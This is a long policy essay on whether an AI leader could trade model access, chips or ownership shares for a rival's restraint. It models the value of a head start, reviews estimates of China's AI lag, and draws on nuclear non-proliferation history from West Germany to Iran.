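A leader could also offer continuing access to its newest systems. Suppose the value of AI doubles every D months and the rival's own systems stay L months behind. The leader's systems are then always worth 2^(L/D) times the rival's, so access adds

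2^(L/D) − 1

times what the rival already has.

| Rival's lag | Value doubles every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6% | 12% | 41% |
| 4 months | 12% | 26% | 100% |
| 8 months | 26% | 59% | 300% |
| 12 months | 41% | 100% | 700% |

A four-month lead can therefore be worth little or a great deal, depending on how much of a doubling fits into four months.

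Nobody knows D. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles about every four months. But an AI that can do a two-hour task isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one that can do a one-hour task.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capabilities index and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Those points don't translate directly into value. The pace can also change, and it almost doubled in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

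The formula is best used for periods of a year or two. If the value of AI doubled every year forever, and the rival discounted at 5 per cent, access would be worth an infinite amount today.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones, but they measure different things.

In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

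The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models from four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated attack against a company network, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

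The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs the official American evaluations, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of two months. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to train a model for. For a benefit of 100 a year, a two-month head start is worth about 17 and an eight-month one about 66, so the choice of tests changes the value of the offer fourfold.

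Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier.

Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building web pages. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reflected the reaction. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best American models at hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never gained the ability to run code of its choosing, which the best American models did about 20 times.

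| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open against closed models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese against American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Open against closed models on cyber | 4 to 7 months |
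| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 against American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models on cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

The usefulness of the lead also depends on the task, which a single score doesn't show. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 per cent chance. But if DeepSeek's model already succeeded 99 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would add less than a percentage point. Both models got 96 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, while on a set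 of hacking challenges GPT-5.5 got 71 per cent and DeepSeek's model got 32 per cent. The American lead is therefore large in hacking, a skill that the US government has strong reasons not to share.

The rival may need little help with ordinary commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. Chinese models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, UK AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek. Access to American models for such work at the normal price would therefore be a weak inducement to settle.

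### From a published lag to a catch-up time

#### Open models and countries

The lag of open models differs from China's lag because some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This mattered little in spring 2026, when Epoch AI gave the open Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus 149.1. But Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models proprietary. If that continues, the open-model lag will overstate how far behind China is.

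Unreleased models can also hide part of the American lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, then the company's most powerful model, about six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

The open-model lag may be the better guide for Russia. A state with a weak AI industry can download a Chinese model, so if it has the chips to run one, it may wait only a few months for what the leader has now. Each Chinese open release reduces what the United States could get from Russia in return for AI.

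#### Looking backwards and forwards

Published lags usually measure how long ago the leader first had what the rival has now, whereas catch-up time is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides advance smoothly at the same pace, and AI has tended to advance in jumps. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag of open models corresponded to an average gap of eight points on its index. A rival gaining 14 points a year would need about seven months to close that gap.

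scaling01 makes the same distinction, and projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its release. An offer, however, counts only from the day the rival receives it. If the United States had handed over Mythos Preview when Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July, China would have had about five to eight months left to wait. At 100 a year, that head start would be worth roughly 44 to 64. The projection simply extends recent trends, so a single unusually good Chinese model could make it too long.

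#### Computing power

Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argues that the shortage will hold China back more over time, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think controls only postpone China's acquisition of very powerful AI. They point out that ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times the performance. On their view, a leader can lengthen T but can't make it permanent.

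Computing power affects both b and T. A rival with few chips can run only a few copies of even an excellent model, so an offer of models may be worth much more if it includes chips. Chips alone are also valuable to such a rival, but less so if it already gets them in other ways. Anthropic cites US charges over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train leading models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

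T also depends on where AI scholars work. According to The Next Web (2026), the number moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017. If many of those who would have moved there work in China instead, T will be shorter.

#### Theft and distillation

A rival that steals a model no longer has to wait for it. If it expects to succeed at a constant rate of x times a year, the value of the head start falls to

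b(1 − e^(−(r + x)T))/(r + x)

Suppose x is 0.5, or one success every two years on average. The value of a three-year head start then falls from 279 to 147, while that of a four-month head start falls only from 33 to 30. Poor security therefore most reduces the value of the offers that would otherwise be worth the most.

Distillation also helps a rival catch up sooner. Anthropic says Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Nobody outside the labs knows how much this helps. scaling01 thinks it explains some of China's progress, but notes that following is easier than leading and that companies may train their models to do well on popular tests.

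As noted earlier, ChinaTalk estimated that China's lag would roughly double if its labs couldn't closely follow American ones. If T rose from seven months to 14, the value of the head start would rise from about 57 to 113. But the rival can use its access to distil the model, which would shorten its catch-up time and make the offer worth less. The leader could restrict that access, though this would make it less useful.

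### Which benefits last?

The table lists the offers in order, from those that lose their value fastest to those that might keep it longest. The durations are rough judgements. The last column compares each offer with what the rival would have to give up.

| Offer | What ends its value | How long it might last | Concession it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of today's best model | The rival builds an equal | Months | A short pause |
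| Continuing model access | The leader cuts it off, or the rival draws level | As long as the lead and the deal | Limits that end if access does |
| Safety methods | New systems need different ones | One or two generations of models | Precautions the rival already half wants |
| Chips | Newer chips outclass them, or the rival makes its own | A few years | Limits lasting about as long |
| Medical advances | The rival would have found or bought the treatment | Years | Part of a wider settlement |
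| Ownership shares | The leader cancels them, or profits disappear | Possibly decades | Long-term limits, if the shares are secure |
| Security assurances | The leader breaks its word | As long as the rival believes them | Long-term limits, alongside other benefits |

Medical advances keep their value longer than most technology because a patient cured during the head start stays cured after the rival catches up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes American policy for ignoring what AI could do for China in healthcare, climate science and green technology. But American companies would probably want to sell new drugs in China anyway. The reward, measured from Baldwin's baseline, would then be only earlier delivery or a lower price.

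Safety methods are a weak inducement for a similar reason. The leader benefits when its rival's AI is safer, so the rival may expect to get the methods whether or not it settles. They may also be of limited use to a company that publishes its models. As UK AISI explains, developers can't monitor or ban users once anyone can run the model privately.

A share in the leader's AI companies, by contrast, can grow in value while the rival catches up. Suppose the share pays 50 a year, rising by 2 per cent annually. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it is worth 50/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 1,667. If the rival sees a 10 per cent yearly risk of confiscation, the value drops to about 385, which is still more than a three-year head start on a system worth 100 a year. Competition from the rival's own companies could reduce the share's value further.

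The leader is unlikely to offer a nuclear-armed rival a security guarantee, which is a promise to defend it. It could more plausibly offer a security assurance. For example, Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government's authority. A wider AI lead would give Beijing more to fear, which would make this assurance more valuable if Beijing still believed it.

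### What would giving up the race cost?

Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to the rival indefinitely, or 2,000 in total at a 5 per cent discount rate. If giving up the race brought a 10 per cent chance of losing all of that, the expected loss would be 200. A one-year head start is worth only 98. A three-year head start is worth 279, which is enough only if the rival thinks the leader is more than 72 per cent likely to deliver it. China will probably match today's best American models in well under a year, so access to those models alone could not offset this risk.

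A rival that accepts continuing access and stops developing its own AI also becomes more dependent on the leader. Suppose it starts four months behind and the value of AI doubles every year. Losing access at the start would reduce the value of the AI it uses by 21 per cent. After a year without progress of its own, the rival is 16 months behind, and losing access would reduce that value by 60 per cent. If the value of AI doubled every four months, the loss would be 50 per cent at the start and 94 per cent after a year. As the deal goes on, access becomes more valuable to the rival, and the leader's threat to withdraw it becomes stronger. A rival that foresees this will count it as a reason not to agree.

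The rival can avoid much of the danger by giving up less. If it pauses one kind of research in return for access that lasts as long as the pause, it can resume that research when the access ends. A permanent stop calls for benefits that last about as long, and a secure ownership share comes closer to that than a copy of a model does.

The Cairo Review essay rejects the idea that the United States could isolate China until it accepted a bargain. It expects neither country to let the other reach AGI first without responding. A rival that put its chance of losing everything at 50 per cent would have an expected loss of 1,000, and would need a head start of almost 14 years to offset it.

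Mutual limits could help more than a larger offer by making that outcome less likely. If they reduced its probability to 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 100, and a head start of just over a year would be enough.

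## What led states to give up nuclear weapons?

Governments have traded technology, money and protection for nuclear restraint since the 1950s, so the hypothetical bargains can be compared with real ones. Several states gave up nuclear weapons or programmes to develop them. Most received something in return, but most also faced pressure, so it is hard to tell which persuaded them.

### Civilian technology for restraint

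President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the UN in December 1953, after the Baruch Plan had failed. The United States would supply research reactors, fuel and training to states that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, would spread the technology and inspect how states used it. Recipients got useful technology early on, but some of it also helped them towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water.

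The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made this exchange a general rule. According to Stafford and Trager, Washington and Moscow had at first agreed, by the end of 1966, only to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Non-aligned governments and the superpowers' own allies objected to a treaty that would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots and give the have-nots nothing. Their objections mattered because American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of these states could build a bomb within ten years.

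From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft. Under Article III of the final treaty, inspections must not hamper economic or technological development. Under Article IV, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of their Goldilocks effect. They argue that the nuclear powers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and that most of the others signed because they were not too close and wanted the help.

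Swango, whom Stafford and Trager discuss, denies that the treaty was such a trade. He argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. A state that can get the technology without signing has no reason to sign for it. This objection is strongest for the early years. After India's test, most of the main suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and Gibbons (2020), whom Stafford and Trager cite, finds that the prospect of civilian technology then persuaded some states to join.

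Others mainly credit pressure from the superpowers. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, describe the NPT as a joint project in which each superpower got its own allies and clients to comply. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If that is right, the NPT is a poor model for a bargain between an AI leader and its main rival, because the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree with each other, as roughly equal powers, before they could offer terms to other states. An American settlement with China on AI would correspond to that earlier agreement.

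It is also unclear whether sharing the technology slowed the spread of weapons. Three studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire the bomb, although governments that already wanted one may have asked for more help. One of the three also finds that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but many of the others had an ally's protection or never wanted a bomb.

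### Allies that could lose their protector

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all relied on the United States for their defence, and Washington used that dependence to restrain them.

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left open making them abroad or getting them from someone else. In 1957 and 1958 it agreed to work on them with France and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended the project after he returned to power in France. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) uses government records to trace what happened next. He concludes that American protection was not enough by itself, because West German leaders doubted it would last, and that Washington also had to threaten to withdraw the protection if Bonn sought its own weapons and assure Bonn that the protection would continue otherwise. West Germany signed the NPT in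 November 1969 and ratified it in 1975, and American troops stayed in the country.

Gerzhoy argues that coercing an ally succeeds only if the ally depends heavily on its protector and believes the assurance. The first condition explains why the threat was believable, since the protector can carry it out by leaving, which is easy and gives the ally nothing to retaliate against. The second condition is Schelling's point about keeping q low.

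South Korea started its programme after the United States withdrew a division of about 20,000 troops in 1971. It negotiated to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 and 1976, American officials warned Seoul that going ahead would endanger the whole relationship, including military support and financing for nuclear power. Seoul ratified the NPT in April 1975 and dropped the French plant in January 1976, although some weapons-related research continued. A year later President Jimmy Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground forces anyway. He suspended the plan in 1979, but Seoul had learned that giving up the plant did not guarantee that the troops would stay.

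Taiwan had more reason to feel cheated. It had begun working towards a bomb after China's first test in 1964, and under American pressure it promised in 1976 to do no reprocessing. In December 1978 Washington announced that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan in order to recognise Beijing. Secret work on the bomb continued until January 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of the programme. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. Taiwan was in a weak position to refuse, because reactors running on American fuel supplied around half its electricity in the mid-1980s. Even with this leverage, the United States needed about 12 years and the help of a well-placed spy to end the programme.

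#### Guarantees and sanctions

Two statistical studies examine how protection affects proliferation across many countries. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, find that states with a security guarantee are significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and support this with a case study of South Korea. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes between alliances, foreign troops and nuclear weapons stationed in the ally's territory. He finds the clearest restraining effect for stationed nuclear weapons, the strongest of the three commitments.

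Neither result shows that guarantees work purely as rewards. An ally that has been protected for 20 years counts on that protection, so in Baldwin's terms its baseline has risen and withdrawal is a punishment. One would expect the correlation that Bleek and Lorber find whether guarantees work by reassuring allies or, as Gerzhoy believes, by giving the protector something to take away.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) makes a similar argument about sanctions. It combines statistics on proliferation from 1950 to 2000, a data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made sanctions against proliferators much more likely. Miller finds that sanctions have since been ineffective against programmes already under way, but the prospect of them has deterred states from starting.

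Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend on American trade and protection, and the threat of sanctions deters all eight. The other two are isolated, so they start programmes and continue them after sanctions are imposed. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find two failures and no successes, even though the threat kept eight governments from starting. Miller's finding fits the general view that deterrence is easier than compellence. It also suggests that the states that persist are those least exposed to the leading state's economic pressure.

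### Arsenals without control, and a programme bought abroad

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. But Moscow kept the launch codes, and Ukraine lacked the facilities to maintain the warheads for long. Its economy was also collapsing, with prices rising roughly a hundredfold in 1993, and Washington made clear that aid and closer relations depended on disarmament.

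In January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a statement under which Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them with fuel for Ukrainian power stations, starting with 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million to help with dismantling and soon doubled the sum. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia undertook to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, which was a security assurance rather than a security guarantee.

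The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. Ukraine received the promised fuel and money, which were due within a few years, while it still had warheads to withhold. The promise to respect its borders was open-ended, and Russia broke it by seizing Crimea in 2014 and again by launching a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar assurances. Kazakhstan gave up about 1,400 warheads by April 1995 and sold the United States around 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Belarus returned the last of its 81 mobile missiles to Russia in November 1996. In 2023 Russia said it had begun moving shorter-range nuclear weapons back into Belarus at the Belarusian government's invitation.

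Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear assistance was important in persuading Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. The reactor fuel was valuable to a country short of energy, but Ukraine could not readily fire the weapons it was giving up. Its cost of complying, c, was therefore much lower than you would expect from the number of warheads.

Libya had less to give up because it was still far from having a weapon. It had bought centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and a bomb design from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Its officials approached Britain in March 2003, just before the United States invaded Iraq. In October American and allied officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced its programme.

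People who credit the threat point to Iraq. Those who credit the rewards point out that Libya had been trying to end its isolation since the 1990s and had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999. In August 2003 it also agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of the victims of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, after which the UN lifted its sanctions. The United States lifted most of its own trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But in 2011 NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces in response to his attacks on an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Although NATO's reasons for bombing had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, North Korea publicly cited his fate as a reason not to disarm.

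### North Korea's Agreed Framework

In June 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. Instead, after former president Carter visited Pyongyang, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its plutonium production under IAEA inspection and eventually dismantle the plants. An American-led consortium would build it two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. The United States would give North Korea formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the two countries would move towards normal relations.

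The reactors were expected to cost over $4 billion, with South Korea and Japan paying for most of the work. The United States spent about $400 million on the consortium, mainly for oil. Over roughly eight years, that was about $50 million a year to keep the known plutonium plants idle, much less than any war would have cost.

Both sides fell short of their promises. Oil deliveries were often late, sanctions relief came slowly, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped delivering oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

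Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, compares states that began nuclear weapons activities to see which of them stopped. She finds that rewards are most likely to succeed when the state also faces a threat of military force if it refuses. Libya and the Agreed Framework both fit this pattern. The threat may help by making refusal worse for that state, or by persuading the state making the offer that a generous deal is better than a war. In 1994 the danger of a Korean war gave both Washington and Pyongyang a good reason to bargain.

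### Iran's agreement and the war

Sanctions on Iran grew for almost a decade before the 2015 agreement. NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* describes UN sanctions imposed in December 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2010, alongside American measures that cut Iran off from trade with many countries. The sanctions made a deal valuable to Tehran but did not stop the nuclear programme, which grew from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 over the same period.

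The July 2015 agreement required less of Iran than Washington had earlier demanded. Iran could keep enriching uranium, but for 15 years it could enrich only to 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. It also had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept close inspection. In return, it got relief from nuclear-related sanctions and access to frozen assets, which the US Treasury put at over $100 billion, of which perhaps half was free to spend.

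The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, less than two and a half years after sanctions relief began, and reimposed US sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran waited about a year before exceeding the limits, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Efforts to restore the agreement failed, and UN sanctions returned in 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes.

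#### From the 2025 strikes to the June memorandum

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended inspections of the bombed sites. The IAEA had planned to visit a new enrichment plant near Isfahan on the day the bombing started, and still does not know the plant's exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

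A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil. On 21 March, Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait or lose its energy infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). He then postponed the attack by five days, and later by another ten. On 6 April, two days before a ceasefire, Iran rejected a 15-point American peace plan and answered with ten points of its own.

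On 17 June, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which the strait was to reopen. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out the terms. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to deal with its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The United States agreed to end all its sanctions, including those at the UN. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, which would also have to settle whether Iran could enrich uranium at all.

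The offer to Iran was large. The National's *US and Iran agree peace framework* (2026) reported that Iran might recover about $24 billion of its own frozen assets and wanted the first $12 billion before wider talks began. The war had already cost American taxpayers more than that, an estimated $30 billion.

Accepting also exposed Iran's leaders to opposition at home. Turani (2026), in *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US*, reports that crowds chanted death threats against the negotiators, as some had in 2015, and that parts of the Revolutionary Guards found the return of inspectors to the damaged sites unacceptable. But the final talks hardly tested this opposition, because the ceasefire broke down within two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. In July the United States reinstated its naval blockade.

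#### Where Iran stands in December 2026

Iran remains a member of the NPT and says it does not want nuclear weapons. Before the 2025 strikes it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough, if enriched further, for around ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure. Many believe the material is still near Isfahan, but inspectors have not been able to check. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use.

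The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September by 23 votes to three, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China opposed the move, and either can veto new penalties (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). When the board met again on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

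Support in Tehran for leaving the treaty has spread beyond parliament. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the government to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). The head of parliament's national security committee later said members would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided on it, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

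Negotiations have stalled. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* describes Iran's standing offer to reopen the strait within 48 hours of the United States lifting the blockade and sanctions. On 1 December Trump said Washington was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*. Fakti.bg's *Trump* points out that he named no conditions for resuming talks. Iran therefore has little reason to give way, because it does not know what would end the pressure.

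The strikes have had some success as brute force. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has seen no sign that Iran has tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But the strikes have so far failed to coerce Iran into giving a verified account of its uranium, the one thing that needs its cooperation. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president kept threatening its nuclear sites. That may be an excuse, but Iran does have little reason to admit inspectors if it expects more bombing either way. Inspectors would also reveal where the uranium is to any future attacker, much as Stalin might have feared in 1946.

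The war provides some evidence that force can work. Iran agreed to the June memorandum under a blockade and after nearly six weeks of bombing earlier in the year, and promised to dilute uranium it had built up since the 2015 deal collapsed. But the United States also had to offer to end all sanctions to get that promise. In 2015 it had obtained stricter and more detailed limits without war, and Iran had complied with them.

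### South Africa

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, and rewards do not explain why. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989. South Africa dismantled its six finished bombs, joined the NPT in July 1991, and admitted in March 1993 that it had built them.

No foreign government had bought South Africa's bombs. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had lost most of their purpose. De Klerk's government was also preparing to negotiate an end to white minority rule, and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs. South Africa wanted to end its isolation, but the main sanctions against it were about apartheid. In terms of the inequality, c had fallen close to zero or below it, so South Africa could disarm without an offer or a threat. A study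 that counted this as a success for sanctions or rewards would credit them with a decision South Africa had its own reasons to make.

### What the cases have in common

| State | Offer | Threat | Dependence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Continued protection | Loss of protection | Very high | Joined the NPT; American troops stayed |
| South Korea | Continued protection; nuclear cooperation | Review of the whole relationship | Very high | Dropped the French plant; the US planned a troop withdrawal, then suspended it |
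| Taiwan | Continued support and reactor fuel | Loss of both | Very high | Promised to stop in 1976, stopped in 1988; the US ended the defence treaty |
| Ukraine | Fuel, money, security assurances | Isolation and loss of aid | High, on both Russia and the West | Gave up all warheads; Russia broke its assurance |
| Libya | End of sanctions and isolation | Continued sanctions; possibly force | Moderate | Gave up its programme; NATO helped topple Gaddafi eight years later |
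| North Korea, 1994 | Reactors, oil, better relations | Sanctions; possible airstrikes | Low on the US | Plutonium freeze for about eight years, then the bomb |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief; limited enrichment | Sanctions; possible airstrikes | Low on the US, but exposed to sanctions | Complied until after the US withdrew |
| South Africa | None specific to the bombs | None specific to the bombs | Little bearing on the decision | Dismantled six bombs |

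Pressure worked most clearly on states that depended on the United States for their defence. Hostile states gave up less. North Korea and Iran accepted limits they could reverse, and they reversed them once the deals broke down, so the other side got only a pause. A pause of eight years could still be very valuable to a leader in AI that wants time to make the technology safer.

This selection of cases makes both approaches look more effective than they are, because it leaves out states that took the money or endured the pressure and built the bomb anyway. In 1981 the United States offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years, partly hoping to slow its nuclear programme. Washington also needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so until 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, it kept certifying that Pakistan had no bomb, which let Pakistan keep the aid without complying.

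China is the failed case most relevant to an AI settlement. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a sample atomic bomb and technical data, then withdrew the promise in 1959 as relations between the two governments broke down. China had depended heavily on Soviet engineers, but it finished the work alone and tested a bomb in October 1964. Losing Soviet help delayed China by a few years at most and gave it a lasting reason not to depend on foreign technology.

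### How far can a modest lead go?

None of the states that gave up nuclear weapons was an established nuclear great power, and the United States was far ahead of all of them. In 1975 the American economy was more than 70 times the size of South Korea's. Today it is roughly one and a half times the size of China's. China also does not rely on American troops for its defense, as South Korea did, and unlike Iran, it can retaliate with nuclear weapons if the United States attacks it.

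The record of compellence is therefore more discouraging than its successes suggest. The threats that worked best were threats to stop protecting an ally, which the United States cannot make to a rival. When it has used force against a hostile state, it has controlled the air and faced no nuclear retaliation, yet it still has not obtained inspections. A state with a small AI lead over China would start from a much worse position.

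The evidence on inducement is more favorable but does not establish the other half of the claim. The United States got real limits on the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran, two hostile governments that it could not have occupied or disarmed without unacceptable losses. It offered them mostly oil, reactors and relief from sanctions. Its power to impose sanctions came from its place in world trade and finance, not from a lead in any one technology. These cases show that a large lead is not always necessary to make a useful offer, but they cannot show that a small lead in AI would be enough, because no such lead was on offer in any of them.

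The NPT is the closest precedent for inducing a rival to settle. Some of the states whose agreement was needed could have built a bomb within ten years, and civilian nuclear technology was part of what they wanted in return. But ten years is a long time to catch up in AI. The treaty also did not require those states to let a hostile power get further ahead in the technology that mattered most to them, and their neighbours would be giving up the same weapons.

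Agreements between the nuclear great powers have been different. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each reduced their deployed strategic arsenals to about 6,000 warheads in return for the other's reductions. Neither paid the other to disarm, and neither gave up its deterrent or accepted a lasting disadvantage.

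## Why would a rival trust the leader's promise?

Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders long after Ukraine had given up its nuclear warheads. An AI leader could break its promise to a rival in the same way. The leader has good reason to keep its promise while the rival could still rejoin the race, but a rival that has stopped falls further behind, so the leader has less to fear from cheating it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides know now that one of them will later gain by breaking the bargain.

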